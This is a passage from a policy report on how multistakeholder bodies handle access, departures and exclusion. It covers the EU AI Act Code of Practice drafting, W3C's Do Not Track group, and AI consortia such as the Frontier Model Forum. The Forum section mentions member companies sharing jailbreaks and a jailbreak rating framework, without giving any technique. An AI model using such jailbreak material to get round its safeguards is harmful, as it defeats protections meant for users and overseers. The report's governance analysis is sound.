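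The confidentiality rules were stricter for people more closely involved in the drafting. The providers' workshops were held under the Chatham House rule, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). Under this rule, people may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The chairs signed a declaration that forbids them, until July 2030, to disclose details of the drafting without the AI Office's written approval.

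The AI Office has not said whether it turned down any applicants, and there is no known court case about a rejection. No one appears to have publicly reported being expelled. The known departures were voluntary. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation that had warned about deepfakes and propaganda, left in protest.

### Who influenced the text

According to a later account by one of the co-chairs, the chairs wrote the drafts themselves, and the AI Office did not always like the result. The chairs could adopt rules that some or even most participants rejected, and they sometimes did. But they could not give the Code legal effect. That required companies to sign it, and the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to find it adequate.

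The AI Office influenced every stage. It selected the chairs, wrote the questions for the first consultation, and gave legal advice throughout. It added a note to the second draft suggesting that some of the material on systemic risk might belong in the Office's own guidelines. It also largely kept control of the contested template for the public summary of a model's training data, although the AI Act lists that summary among the subjects for a code. Every provider has to complete the template, including those that refuse to sign the Code.

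National governments had much less influence, mainly because the AI Board set up its group on general-purpose AI only at the end of 2024, after drafting had started. The European Parliament has no role in this part of the Act, but the chairs and the AI Office consulted its members in every round.

| Group | Access to the chairs | Power over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Working groups, written comments, separate workshops, private meetings | To sign all of the Code, part of it or none |
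| Civil society, copyright holders, academics, other companies | Working groups, written comments, private meetings on request, a few late workshops | To criticise the Code in public, or leave |
| National governments | Meetings through the AI Board | To judge, with the AI Office, whether the Code was adequate |
| AI Office | Constant contact and legal advice | To choose the chairs and judge the Code; the Commission could replace an inadequate one with its own rules |

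The co-chair believes the final text already reflected the limits of what all the key groups would accept, because otherwise the signatures and official approval could not have followed within three weeks. This inference is reasonable and suggests that the important bargaining took place before July 10, largely out of public view. Nobody held a vote, and no single group controlled the drafting, signing and approval, so it is hard to tell who was responsible for any particular clause. The confidentiality declaration makes this harder because it covers the chairs, who are best placed to say who asked for what.

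### The charge of privileged access

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving large technology companies a structural advantage. The Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* drew on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers.

Its main evidence was the providers' workshops. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the organisations invited. The other 350 or so organisations could only submit written comments and attend the crowded online meetings. The Commission promised in October 2024, and again in December, to give everyone minutes of the workshops, but insiders said it never did.

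Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs announced plans for one in March 2025, along with workshops for companies that build on AI models. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 complained that the civil society workshop came at the end of the process, when officials said only minor changes were still possible.

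Participants also struggled to organise. Nicole Pfister Fetz, who runs the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names on her screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice, which was especially difficult for organisations where one or two people followed the whole process.

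The Commission denied the charge. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second statement is wrong, because the Commission itself had announced the workshops as an additional opportunity for providers. It could have defended this decision on its merits, but Regnier's answer implied that providers had no additional opportunity.

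Providers also met chairs privately, as did other groups. Alexander Peukert, a co-chair responsible for the copyright rules, published his appointments in Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*. He met AI companies at least nine times outside the official workshops: OpenAI twice, and Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Midjourney, Hugging Face and Alibaba once each. He also had five meetings with a picture agency, a news agency and publishers' associations, and one with Open Future, a non-profit that works on digital policy. Publishing the list took little effort and was a useful precaution. The complaints about access would be easier to judge if all thirteen chairs had done the same.

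A more serious allegation concerned the months after the third draft. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote at the end of June that the Commission had shown the latest version only to a few leading American companies. They give no source for this. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Peukert's list does little to settle the matter, because it covers just one chair and leaves out the Commission's own meetings. It includes discussions of the final version with the German, Italian and Finnish governments in late June, but none with a company. The human rights organisation WITNESS also complained afterwards of a "closed-doors process conducted with industry".

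### Did access change the Code?

Corporate Europe Observatory's best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the list of risks that providers must assess to an optional list. The chairs did so in the third draft. They also weakened several copyright measures that the companies had opposed. For example, companies that used other people's datasets would no longer have to run copyright checks on them, but only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information.

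Children's and human rights groups acknowledged the co-chairs' efforts but protested in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that the draft had made it voluntary to take measures against child abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and violations of fundamental rights. Authors' and performers' organisations had complained in the European Federation of Journalists' *AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the second draft failed to take their comments into account.

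The identical wording shows that two competitors coordinated their lobbying. The lobbying may have caused the later change, but the change does not prove it. The chairs may have been convinced by the companies' legal argument that the draft went beyond the AI Act, which they could also have read in a written comment. Minutes of the workshops would have let outsiders compare what the companies said with what the chairs changed.

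The earlier second draft had included some changes that favored providers and others that demanded more of them. The chairs reassured providers that reporting a serious incident was not an admission of wrongdoing and limited the cases in which they would need outside evaluators. But the chairs also wanted providers to review their safety plans every six months instead of every year, and to supply much more detail about their training data.

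There was also a dispute about the consultants who helped run the process. The AI Office had hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Microsoft had given Wavestone a partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank. Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. This work can be influential, because a chair with hundreds of submissions may rely on the summaries.

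Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties weren't illegal and don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem. The two campaign groups took their complaint to the European Ombudswoman in June, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The AI Office had publicly set a strict test of independence for the unpaid chairs. It would have been sensible to publish the consultants' declarations of interest as well.

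### Leave or stay

Reporters Without Borders left, but other civil society groups stayed because they thought leaving would make the Code weaker. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that by staying, the groups let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but that without them even the minimum protections might disappear.

A walkout is most effective when the people who remain need the person who left. The Commission could finish the Code without any particular human rights group, and it did. It had more reason to worry about the companies, because a code that no major developer signed would have been "a joke", as another civil society representative put it. A developer could therefore put pressure on the drafters by saying that it might not sign.

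Meta openly threatened not to sign the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati describe a flat refusal in February 2025, five months before the text was final. They argue that some EU officials had begun to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed, which rewarded such threats. Muting a participant or limiting their speaking time doesn't prevent them. Meta's refusal also wasn't evidence of bad faith, since the Code was voluntary.

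If the Code had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules on all providers, and these might well have been stricter. This gave companies that disliked the Code a reason to keep working on it.

### The complaint that developers were outnumbered

Google, by contrast, told the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers. Laura Caroli, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the case more fully in *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. She estimated that industry made up about 20 percent of participants, including smaller companies that only use other companies' models. She argued that a Code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy, because companies could ignore it and comply with the Act in some other way.

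Some lobbyists also doubted that the chairs were neutral. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". It would be fairer to call the chairs academics and policy researchers, but a company might still suspect that people who study AI risks for a living would favour strict rules. Campaign groups had similar doubts about the consultants who helped run the process.

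The law supports a larger role for providers. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office may invite all providers to participate in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academics and other experts "may support the process". Providers are also the only ones who can sign the Code and have to carry out its measures. They know most about how their models work and would have to run any required tests, so a chair has good reason to ask them whether a test is feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which the Commission included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access.

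Google was counting participants, while the campaign groups were counting hours with the people who wrote the text, so both could be right about their own figures. Since nobody voted on the text, being in a minority did little to disadvantage the developers. A company with a workshop invitation, several policy staff and a private meeting with a chair was better placed to influence the text than a charity whose only employee on the subject was waiting for people to vote for her question.

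The separate workshops were not necessarily a mistake. The law allowed them, and technical discussions are easier with thirty organisations than with four hundred. The Commission's failures were the missing minutes and a civil society workshop held too late to change much, and both would have been easy to avoid. It seems to have learned from the criticism. When work began on the next code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content, it published the minutes of the working group meetings and a list of participants.

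### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed the Code in the weeks after publication, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and smaller European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Google had earlier cast doubt on whether it would take part. Meta refused to sign. On the day the final text came out, the trade association CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Leading members of the European Parliament were more positive, calling it a compromise that kept the core protections despite intense lobbying.

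xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The AI Act provides for a different kind of partial signature, in which a company without highly advanced models signs only the chapters that apply to it. It does not mention a company that accepts the demanding safety chapter and rejects the two general ones. The Commission accepted xAI's signature anyway, and its guidelines say that a company loses the benefits of the Code only for the chapters it leaves out.

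This was possible partly because the chairs had ended up with three separate documents, so a company can refuse the chapter it dislikes and still commit to the rest. For most of the process the Commission had spoken of a single Code. A Code that companies could only accept or reject as a whole would have been simpler to explain, but it would have given a company that objected to the copyright rules a reason to fight the entire text or stay out.

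But selective signing disadvantages the groups that bargained over the whole package. Copyright holders who had accepted weaker wording in the hope of more signatures got nothing in return from xAI. If many companies chose their chapters this way, future drafters would struggle to trade a concession in one chapter for a commitment in another. Each chapter's chairs would in effect negotiate alone, without the coordinating chair that the AI Office had originally planned.

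Companies that sign the Code keep some access to officials through a taskforce that the European Commission runs for signatories. The taskforce has met at least four times and has discussed the safety and copyright chapters. The AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years, so the dispute over access is likely to return.

### A co-chair for each side

The AI Act also created an Advisory Forum, a standing body that advises the Commission and the AI Board. The Commission selected its 174 members from more than 700 applications, and they first met in June 2026. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that on November 16 the members elected two co-chairs for two years, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views. Catarina Nunes Santos, the commercial co-chair, is a senior executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese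 data analytics company. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, the non-commercial co-chair, works at the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights.

The Code's chairs were supposed to have no interest in the result, but the Forum's co-chairs openly represent interests, so nobody has to investigate whether they are secretly partial. The Forum's members also chose the co-chairs and adopted the rules of procedure, whereas the AI Office appointed the Code's chairs and designed their process. Under the Forum's arrangement, Pfister Fetz and Google would each have had a co-chair with a duty to represent their side.

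Dividing members into two camps is crude, though. Caroli had counted at least three kinds of civil society organisation in the Code process: those worried about catastrophic risks, those concerned with consumer and human rights, and those representing copyright holders. Companies were divided too, since a business that buys access to a model wants more information about it than the developer may want to give. An executive at a small analytics company therefore might not speak for OpenAI's interests.

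Paired co-chairs also don't make the membership equal. Only 36 of the 174 members represent registered non-profits, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). Academics may add to the non-commercial side, but if all members vote for both co-chairs, companies can help choose the person who is supposed to represent their opponents. ECNL also complained that the Commission took nine months to select the members and that the Forum missed important decisions in the first half of 2026 as a result.

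The Forum only gives advice, so when its co-chairs disagree, they can report both opinions and let the Commission decide. The Code's chairs had to produce a single text that companies would sign and regulators would approve, and a legal deadline had already passed. Two elected representatives of opposing sides would have found this much harder, and either could have delayed the Code by refusing to agree.

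## The World Wide Web Consortium: a neutral co-chair for Do Not Track

The EU Code had independent chairs from the start. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, tried adding one to its Do Not Track group after the group had deadlocked over web privacy. The case is a useful comparison because the group argued largely on a public mailing list. W3C appointed the law professor Peter Swire as co-chair in November 2012. He resigned nine months later, and the main advertising coalition left the group three weeks after that.

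### What the signal asked for

Advertising companies often recognise a browser by storing a cookie, a small file containing a unique identifier, on the user's device. When the same browser opens another site that carries the company's advertisements, the company reads the identifier and adds the visit to its records. Do Not Track (DNT) let people object by changing one browser setting. The browser then attaches a short signal, DNT:1, to every page request. The signal doesn't block anything. Each site decides whether to honour it, so its meaning depends on agreement among sites.

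W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group first met in September 2011 to settle what a Do Not Track signal meant. Matthias Schunter, then at IBM, chaired the work on how browsers should send the signal. Aleecia McDonald, then at the browser maker Mozilla, chaired the harder work on what a site had to do when it received one.

Advertisers mostly understood DNT as a request not to receive targeted advertisements, and expected to keep collecting data. Consumer groups and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted companies to collect much less data. Browser makers wanted to satisfy their own customers, and in May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would turn DNT on by default. The group agreed in June that browsers should not do this. Computerworld reported that Yahoo and other sites said they would ignore the signal from Microsoft's browser.

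By the autumn, advertisers were accusing privacy advocates of trying to undermine their industry, and advocates were accusing advertisers of bad faith, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Do Not Track May Be Back on Track*.

### Swire's method

W3C (2012) announced on November 28 that Swire would replace McDonald. He worked for none of the companies or campaign groups involved, but the EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) noted that he had criticised the advertising industry's self-regulation that summer. Both sides welcomed him, but for incompatible reasons. The lawyer for the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade associations, hoped Swire would steer the group away from public policy and back to technical questions. The EFF looked forward to "powerful standards for protecting online privacy".

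He began by meeting dozens of participants, including the leaders of each of the DAA's member associations. At a three-day meeting in February 2013, he asked everyone to assume good faith, then proposed five criteria for the group's result. It should be a W3C standard, fit the group's charter, change the status quo significantly, reduce tracking in a way the group could explain to users, and win wide adoption. Few people objected, but the group never formally adopted the list. The criteria of significant change and wide adoption conflicted, because the companies that would have to adopt the standard were the ones whose practices it would change.

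In W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on What Base Text to Use* (2013), Swire and Schunter described how outsiders helped the group check factual claims. An advertising representative had said that US accounting law required companies to keep detailed browsing records for up to seven years, so two accountants from Deloitte briefed the group on the rules. Advertisers also said they needed a year's records to prove they had delivered a campaign, but the president of the council that expected those records told the group that it waived the requirement when companies asked on privacy grounds. The group still could not agree on how long companies should keep the data.

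One possible compromise was to aim advertisements at groups of at least 1,024 people with similar interests, without having to identify individuals. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but wanted to keep using unique identifiers to sort people into them. Privacy advocates objected to the identifiers themselves.

In the spring, the DAA, browser makers, regulators and some consumer groups negotiated a draft framework, which the DAA's lawyer presented to everyone else. In May the whole group agreed that it had made enough progress to aim for a nearly complete standard by the end of July.

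### The July decision

On June 10, Swire circulated a draft with one option for each disputed point, whereas earlier drafts had listed several. The DAA and its allies responded with a rewrite that would have limited how long companies could keep the exact addresses of the pages someone had visited. Companies could still have collected and used general information about the person's presumed interests, such as travel, as the law firm Perkins Coie (2013) explained.

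The chairs asked for objections to each text and decided without a vote. Under W3C's rules, groups should prefer the proposal that attracts the weakest objections, even over one with a large majority but a few strong opponents. On July 15, Swire (2013) sent the group the chairs' decision to continue with the June draft. The chairs found that the DAA's text would not change the status quo enough.

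The DAA's managing director, Mastria (2013), wrote in its withdrawal letter that Swire had rejected the DAA's efforts "out of hand" and abandoned W3C's established procedure. Swire replied that the chairs had issued about 40 single-spaced pages of reasons and that the group had used the same mechanism before he joined. The DAA's charge is hard to reconcile with those 40 pages or with the months the group had spent on its proposals. But the chairs had moved fast, giving members only ten days' notice of the deadline for objections and deciding three days after it.

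Roy Fielding (2013), an engineer at Adobe, agreed that the June draft was the better starting point, but said that the chairs had considered objections only to the DAA's text. He also said they had repeatedly stopped the group from discussing what "tracking" meant, and concluded, "We have no common goal."

Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student who argued for stricter privacy rules, also thought the group lacked clear rules for making decisions. Since people on opposite sides made this complaint, it probably had some basis. Swire had come in as a facilitator, but by July he was circulating the main draft and helping to judge the objections to it. The EU Code's chairs also did both jobs, but their participants knew this from the start.

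### Departures and a confusing poll

Mayer resigned at the end of July. In his resignation letter, which AdExchanger published, he counted 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails. Swire resigned on August 27 to join a presidential panel on intelligence. The DAA withdrew on September 17. Swire wrote to the group the same day that he no longer saw "any workable path to a standard" that both sides would actively support.

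W3C replaced him with two people from interested organisations, Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Carl Cargill of Adobe. The chairs had already announced a poll on what to do next. Schunter (2013) set out five options, from following the chairs' plan to stopping work, and said that W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, would decide whether the group continued.

The poll closed on October 9 with 43 responses, and 66 members did not vote. Sam Pfeifle, writing for a privacy professionals' association, reported that 26 people opposed the chairs' plan and 16 supported it. Stopping was the first choice of 17 people, but 22 voted against it. The most popular option, with 21 in favour and 15 against, was to finish the technical signal first and return to the sites' obligations later.

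Privacy advocates and advertising groups disagreed on most things, but both voted to disband the group. The co-chairs kept it going anyway, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Do Not Track Talks Will Continue Over Objections*. Brookman (2013) told the group in December that the co-chairs had settled the definition of tracking, again by choosing the option with the weakest objections. This did little to persuade companies to adopt the standard. On January 17, 2019, Jia (2019) announced that W3C had closed the group because adoption "has not proceeded".

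### Did some members stall?

Mayer thought that advertisers had packed the group to make it very hard to reach any agreement they disliked. He told the privacy specialists Tene and Hughes that members could easily reopen an issue the group had discussed for years (*The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, 2014). Another advocate, Alexander Hanff, pointed out that companies could keep tracking people as long as the talks lasted, so they gained from every missed deadline. The original deadline was January 2012.

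Packing the group was expensive but possible. Membership cost a large company more than $68,000, and the DAA sat alongside four of its own member associations and several of those associations' member companies. However, much of the evidence about tactics that Tene and Hughes quote comes from Mayer, who opposed the advertisers. It shows that advertisers had the opportunity and a reason to delay, but not that they planned to.

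The DAA had also helped negotiate the spring framework and had presented it, which a group intent only on delay might not have done. Advocates complained that the DAA's proposals took up too much time, but that would be true of a serious negotiator as well as an obstructive one.

The industry's change of position looks more suspicious, but bad faith requires a hidden aim, and the industry's lawyer explained the reason to the whole group. In February 2012 the DAA had said that it expected to build browser signals into its own opt-out programme within nine months. By July 2013 it was proposing something much weaker. Mike Zaneis, the lawyer for one of its member associations, told the group that between 20 and 25 percent of users were already sending the signal, and that he expected the figure to approach 50 percent soon. For that reason, he said, treating every signal as an opt-out was "no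 longer tenable".

The question of motive came up again when the group was closing. A draft statement in an email thread with W3C's Wendy Seltzer said too few members had been "willing" to implement the standard. Fielding objected that editors should not assume intent when the specification might be badly written or uninteresting.

### Could any chair have bridged the gap?

Zaneis's figures are better evidence of a real conflict of interests. An advertising company loses little by honouring the signal if one user in twenty sends it, but gives up targeting half its audience if half of them do. The same wording therefore became more expensive for advertisers as more browsers sent the signal. Tene and Hughes thought Microsoft's decision to turn DNT on by default might have ended a process that was already stagnant.

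The argument over unique identifiers also left little room for compromise. Advertisers said they would not consider changing their system, while advocates saw little value in a standard that kept the identifiers. Mayer thought groups with radically different views were unlikely to reconcile them in a year of talks. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a privacy campaigner, wrote in the poll that there was "nothing dishonorable" in admitting that the differences were too great. Swire remarked that losing participants have an interest in blaming the procedure. A chair who failed also has an interest in calling the task impossible, but Simpson had no such reason to excuse Swire.

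Fielding's complaint suggests that if Swire had begun by trying to get members to agree on what DNT was supposed to stop, he might have learned in January that they could not, and saved everyone six months. The spring framework suggests that a deal may have been within reach in early 2012, when fewer people were sending the signal. By the time Swire arrived, better chairing probably could not have produced one.

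### Leaving cost very little

Like Meta in the EU negotiations, the DAA had bargaining power because the others needed it. A standard that advertisers ignored would have protected almost nobody. The DAA could also expect to do about as well outside the group, because it already ran its own opt-out programme and promised to extend it. It also lost little influence in the group by leaving. Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group* reported that some of its member associations stayed. Zaneis was still arguing about the poll in the group in October.

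The DAA had used this position well before it left. In October 2012 it sent W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, an open letter complaining that the group was setting public policy. By the DAA's account, Jaffe personally assured it that W3C would follow proper procedures and that Swire would bring the process legitimacy. If so, W3C appointed a neutral co-chair partly to keep the DAA in the group. After the July decision, advertisers hinted that they would ignore the finished standard, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Ad Industry Hints It Will Ignore W3C’s Do-Not-Track Recommendation*. In June 2014, nine months after leaving, the DAA asked W3C to abandon the work (Associations Now, 2014).

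US law made leaving even more attractive. The FTC could act against a company that publicly promised to follow a code and then broke that promise, but not against one that had never promised. The Obama administration wanted to reward companies that followed an approved code by protecting them from enforcement of a new privacy law, but Congress had not passed one. A company that adopted DNT therefore took on a legal risk that it could avoid by refusing. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, companies that reject the Code still have to comply with the law.

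Advocates also expected to manage without an agreement, so neither side had much reason to accept a painful one. Mayer told AdExchanger that browser makers could protect users by technical means even if the talks failed, and that this had shifted bargaining power to consumers. Brookman warned that if the group disbanded, regulators and browser makers would probably escalate their tactics.

This also qualifies the claim that no facilitator could have bridged the gap. How much people will concede depends on what happens to them if they refuse. A credible threat of legislation, which Swire could not create himself, might have made some version of the spring framework acceptable to advertisers. The DAA made its most generous public offer in February 2012, at an event held by the White House and the FTC when the administration was promoting its privacy plans. The timing is consistent with this,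 but the later rise in DNT signals could equally explain why the offer disappeared.

### W3C's rules for removing people

W3C wrote its present guidelines on suspensions in 2020, after the group had closed. A group's chairs or its staff contact, the W3C employee assigned to it, give warnings. Who can then exclude someone depends on how they take part:

| Exclusion | Who decides | What comes first |
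|---|---|---|
| From one group, for someone who has formally joined it | The chief executive | A warning, then a request from the chair and staff contact |
| From one group, for someone who has not formally joined | The group's chairs | At least one warning and a further violation of the code of conduct |
| From all groups | The chief executive and chief operating officer together | An extreme case, such as a death threat |

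If the chair and the staff contact disagree about a request, each explains their reasons to the chief executive. When the person represents a member organisation, the chief executive coordinates the response with that organisation's representative at W3C. A suspension normally covers meetings, email, chat and GitHub, but suspended people can still read anything public and write to W3C's ombuds team.

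W3C's *Guidelines to suspend or remove participants from groups* say that a chair, staff contact or executive accused of unacceptable behaviour should take no part in the decision to ban. This is fairly easy when the accused is a chair, since the chief executive normally makes the decision. But the guidelines name no substitute for an accused chief executive, and unlike the IETF's RFC 9945, they set out no series of appeals.

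These rules would have helped somewhat with the name-calling of 2012, but they would not have resolved the argument over DNT, because objecting to a draft, bringing allies and reopening an old issue do not in themselves violate a code of conduct. The DAA's complaint about Swire concerned his authority to choose a text, which a rule keeping an accused chair out of a decision on a ban would not have affected.

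Exclusion was also the wrong penalty for this group. W3C needed advertisers to adopt the standard, and suspending the DAA in April 2013 would only have removed it a few months before it left on its own in September. Its member associations would still have had their seats, and advertising companies would have had an even better excuse to ignore the signal.

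## Industry and government consortia: when the member is a company

Consortia of AI developers depend on their members even more than W3C depended on advertisers. They have few members, the members compete with one another, and each has information about its own models that the others need. The best-known consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, does not appear to have publicly suspended or expelled a member.

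### What expelling a company involves

A company joins a consortium by signing a contract, which should settle who can end its membership and on what grounds. If the company thinks the other members have broken the contract, it can sue them, and it is more likely to consider this than a person banned from a mailing list.

A rude delegate is a fairly small problem, since the consortium can ask the employer to send someone else. If the delegate is obstructing on the employer's instructions, the consortium may have to expel the company, which also removes colleagues who were doing useful work in other groups. Researchers have studied a similar problem with sanctions on whole online communities.

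Confidentiality makes it harder for a consortium to explain why it expelled a member. If a company misuses a secret that a competitor shared, the consortium can't say much in public without revealing part of the secret. Withholding evidence can draw criticism, as the Python council found when it was criticized for months for withholding links to posts that were mostly public. The expelled company's engineers will also remember what they learned, so the duty of confidentiality has to outlast the membership.

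Under competition law, a court may treat an agreement among rivals to shut out a competitor as an illegal boycott. In 1985 the US Supreme Court considered the case of a purchasing cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member without notice, explanation or a hearing. It held that such an expulsion is not automatically illegal, and that the lack of a hearing did not determine whether it was legal. But it made an exception for a cooperative that has market power or exclusive access to something its members need to compete.

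That exception poses little risk to a consortium that only organises workshops. The risk is greater for one that passes on warnings about security flaws or awards a certificate that customers insist on. Everyone voting on a company's expulsion would also be its competitor. The safeguards that Kiesler and colleagues recommended, such as consistent criteria and a hearing, would therefore also help show that members had a reason other than getting rid of a rival.

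Finally, expelling a company means the remaining members lose information. If six companies each send warnings to the other five, there are 30 one-way channels between them. Expelling one company closes ten of these, including the five that carried its warnings to the companies that stayed.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an American non-profit of the type used for trade associations, though it does not lobby. Its four founders are still members, and Amazon and Meta have joined them. The Forum's *Membership* page says that a company must show it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The company must also publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for dealing with those risks, and have a review process that could delay or suspend a model's release. Finally, it must support safety research, take part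 in the Forum's activities and help pay for its work for at least three years.

These criteria for joining are fairly demanding, but the page does not state whether members must keep meeting them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* counts a model as "frontier" for membership purposes if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Even a well-behaved company might therefore no longer qualify if it fell well over a year behind, and it is unclear what would happen to its seat.

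The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each member company. Most work on policy or public affairs. Such a board can speak for the companies, but it would be awkward as a disciplinary panel because the accused company would have one seat and its competitors the other five. Members of Python's conduct working group withdraw from votes when they have a conflict of interest. If the accused company's board member did the same, every remaining voter would still have a commercial interest in the result.

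Outsiders might have helped. When the companies announced the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they promised a charter and an advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds (the Forum's *Our purpose*). The annual report names no advisory board, and the Forum does not appear to have published the charter.

The Forum also depends on members' fees, which gives the members more leverage than the Forum has. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year. If the six companies paid equal shares, each would contribute $500,000, a negligible sum for any of them but a sixth of the Forum's budget.

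### Sharing secrets among rivals

In March 2025 all the member companies signed an agreement to exchange information about the risks of their models. They had spent about a year working out its scope with their technical experts and lawyers, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. Sharing is voluntary and covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round the safeguards in a model
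- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents, all restricted to safety and security. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety protocols. The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples that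 an outsider could check.

None of these documents mentions a penalty for breaking the agreement or a procedure for suspending or expelling a member. The contracts themselves may well include these terms, since lawyers for six large companies probably considered the question, but outsiders can't tell what they decided.

Suppose one member finds a jailbreak that works on every member's models and reports it to the other five. A second member fixes its own model within a day, and its sales staff then tell a hospital that the first member's model is still vulnerable. Selling is not one of the nine permitted uses, so this is a clear breach, and nobody needs to prove what the second member intended when it joined.

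Under a voluntary agreement, a quieter member could do more damage without breaking any rule, by reading everything the others send and contributing nothing. The other members might suspect bad faith, though the company may have found nothing worth reporting or have a cautious legal department. Either way, Ostrom's conditional cooperators would start to hold back their own reports.

Cutting off the company with the indiscreet sales staff would probably be a mistake. The company would not be warned about known jailbreaks that might affect its next model, which would put people at risk, including many who had never heard of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum also says that information-sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. A severe penalty could therefore make the innocent members more secretive too.

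The other companies could respond more mildly by demanding that the sales staff lose access to the reports, or by excluding the offender from one of the Forum's workstreams for a few months while still sending it urgent warnings. The Forum already plans to let other frontier developers take part in the exchange without becoming members, so a company that lost its seat on the board could also continue to receive warnings.

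### Would anyone know if a member left?

No expulsion from the Forum is publicly known, and its membership lists show only growth. This is weak evidence that members have behaved well, because a company the others wanted to remove could agree to resign, and all of them would have a reason not to disclose why.

Outsiders have little information about suspensions and departures, as a recent release shows. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which invites comments until December 21, 2026, quotes executives from five companies praising a new method of rating jailbreaks, but nobody from Meta. Meta was still on the Forum's list in May, and the missing quotation is weak evidence that it has left, since it may not have sent one in time. But Meta's chief executive spent the summer opposing a related project, and readers have no public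 record to check whether the two facts are connected. The IETF tells participants about any suspension of more than 14 days. A similar rule for consortia that also covered departures would put very little burden on the Forum.

### The NIST consortium

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that specialises in measurement, launched a much larger body, the AI Safety Institute Consortium. More than 280 organisations eventually joined, including AI developers, banks, universities and advocacy groups. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and announced that the consortium would focus on measurement, innovation and AI adoption.

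Six task groups are drafting standards for testing AI systems, building tools to assess risks, looking for gaps in the science of evaluation, studying the weaknesses of generative AI for use in intelligence analysis, writing documentation templates, and comparing ways to measure chemical and biological risks.

NIST accepts new members first-come, first-served, once they submit a complete letter of interest and pass its screening. This is simpler than the European Commission's attempt to balance the groups drafting its Code of Practice, and leaves officials less room to favour anyone. It also means that nobody is responsible for including both critics and developers.

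The research agreement that each member signs with NIST must name everyone who will take part, even informally. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, a new team member cannot participate until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming that person. A company that wanted to replace an excluded delegate would therefore need NIST's signature first. Few other bodies have such control over who represents a member.

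The public can see very little of how NIST uses it. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST shares its current agreement template only with qualifying applicants, so outsiders can't read its provisions for members who break the terms.

### Changing the terms instead of punishing anyone

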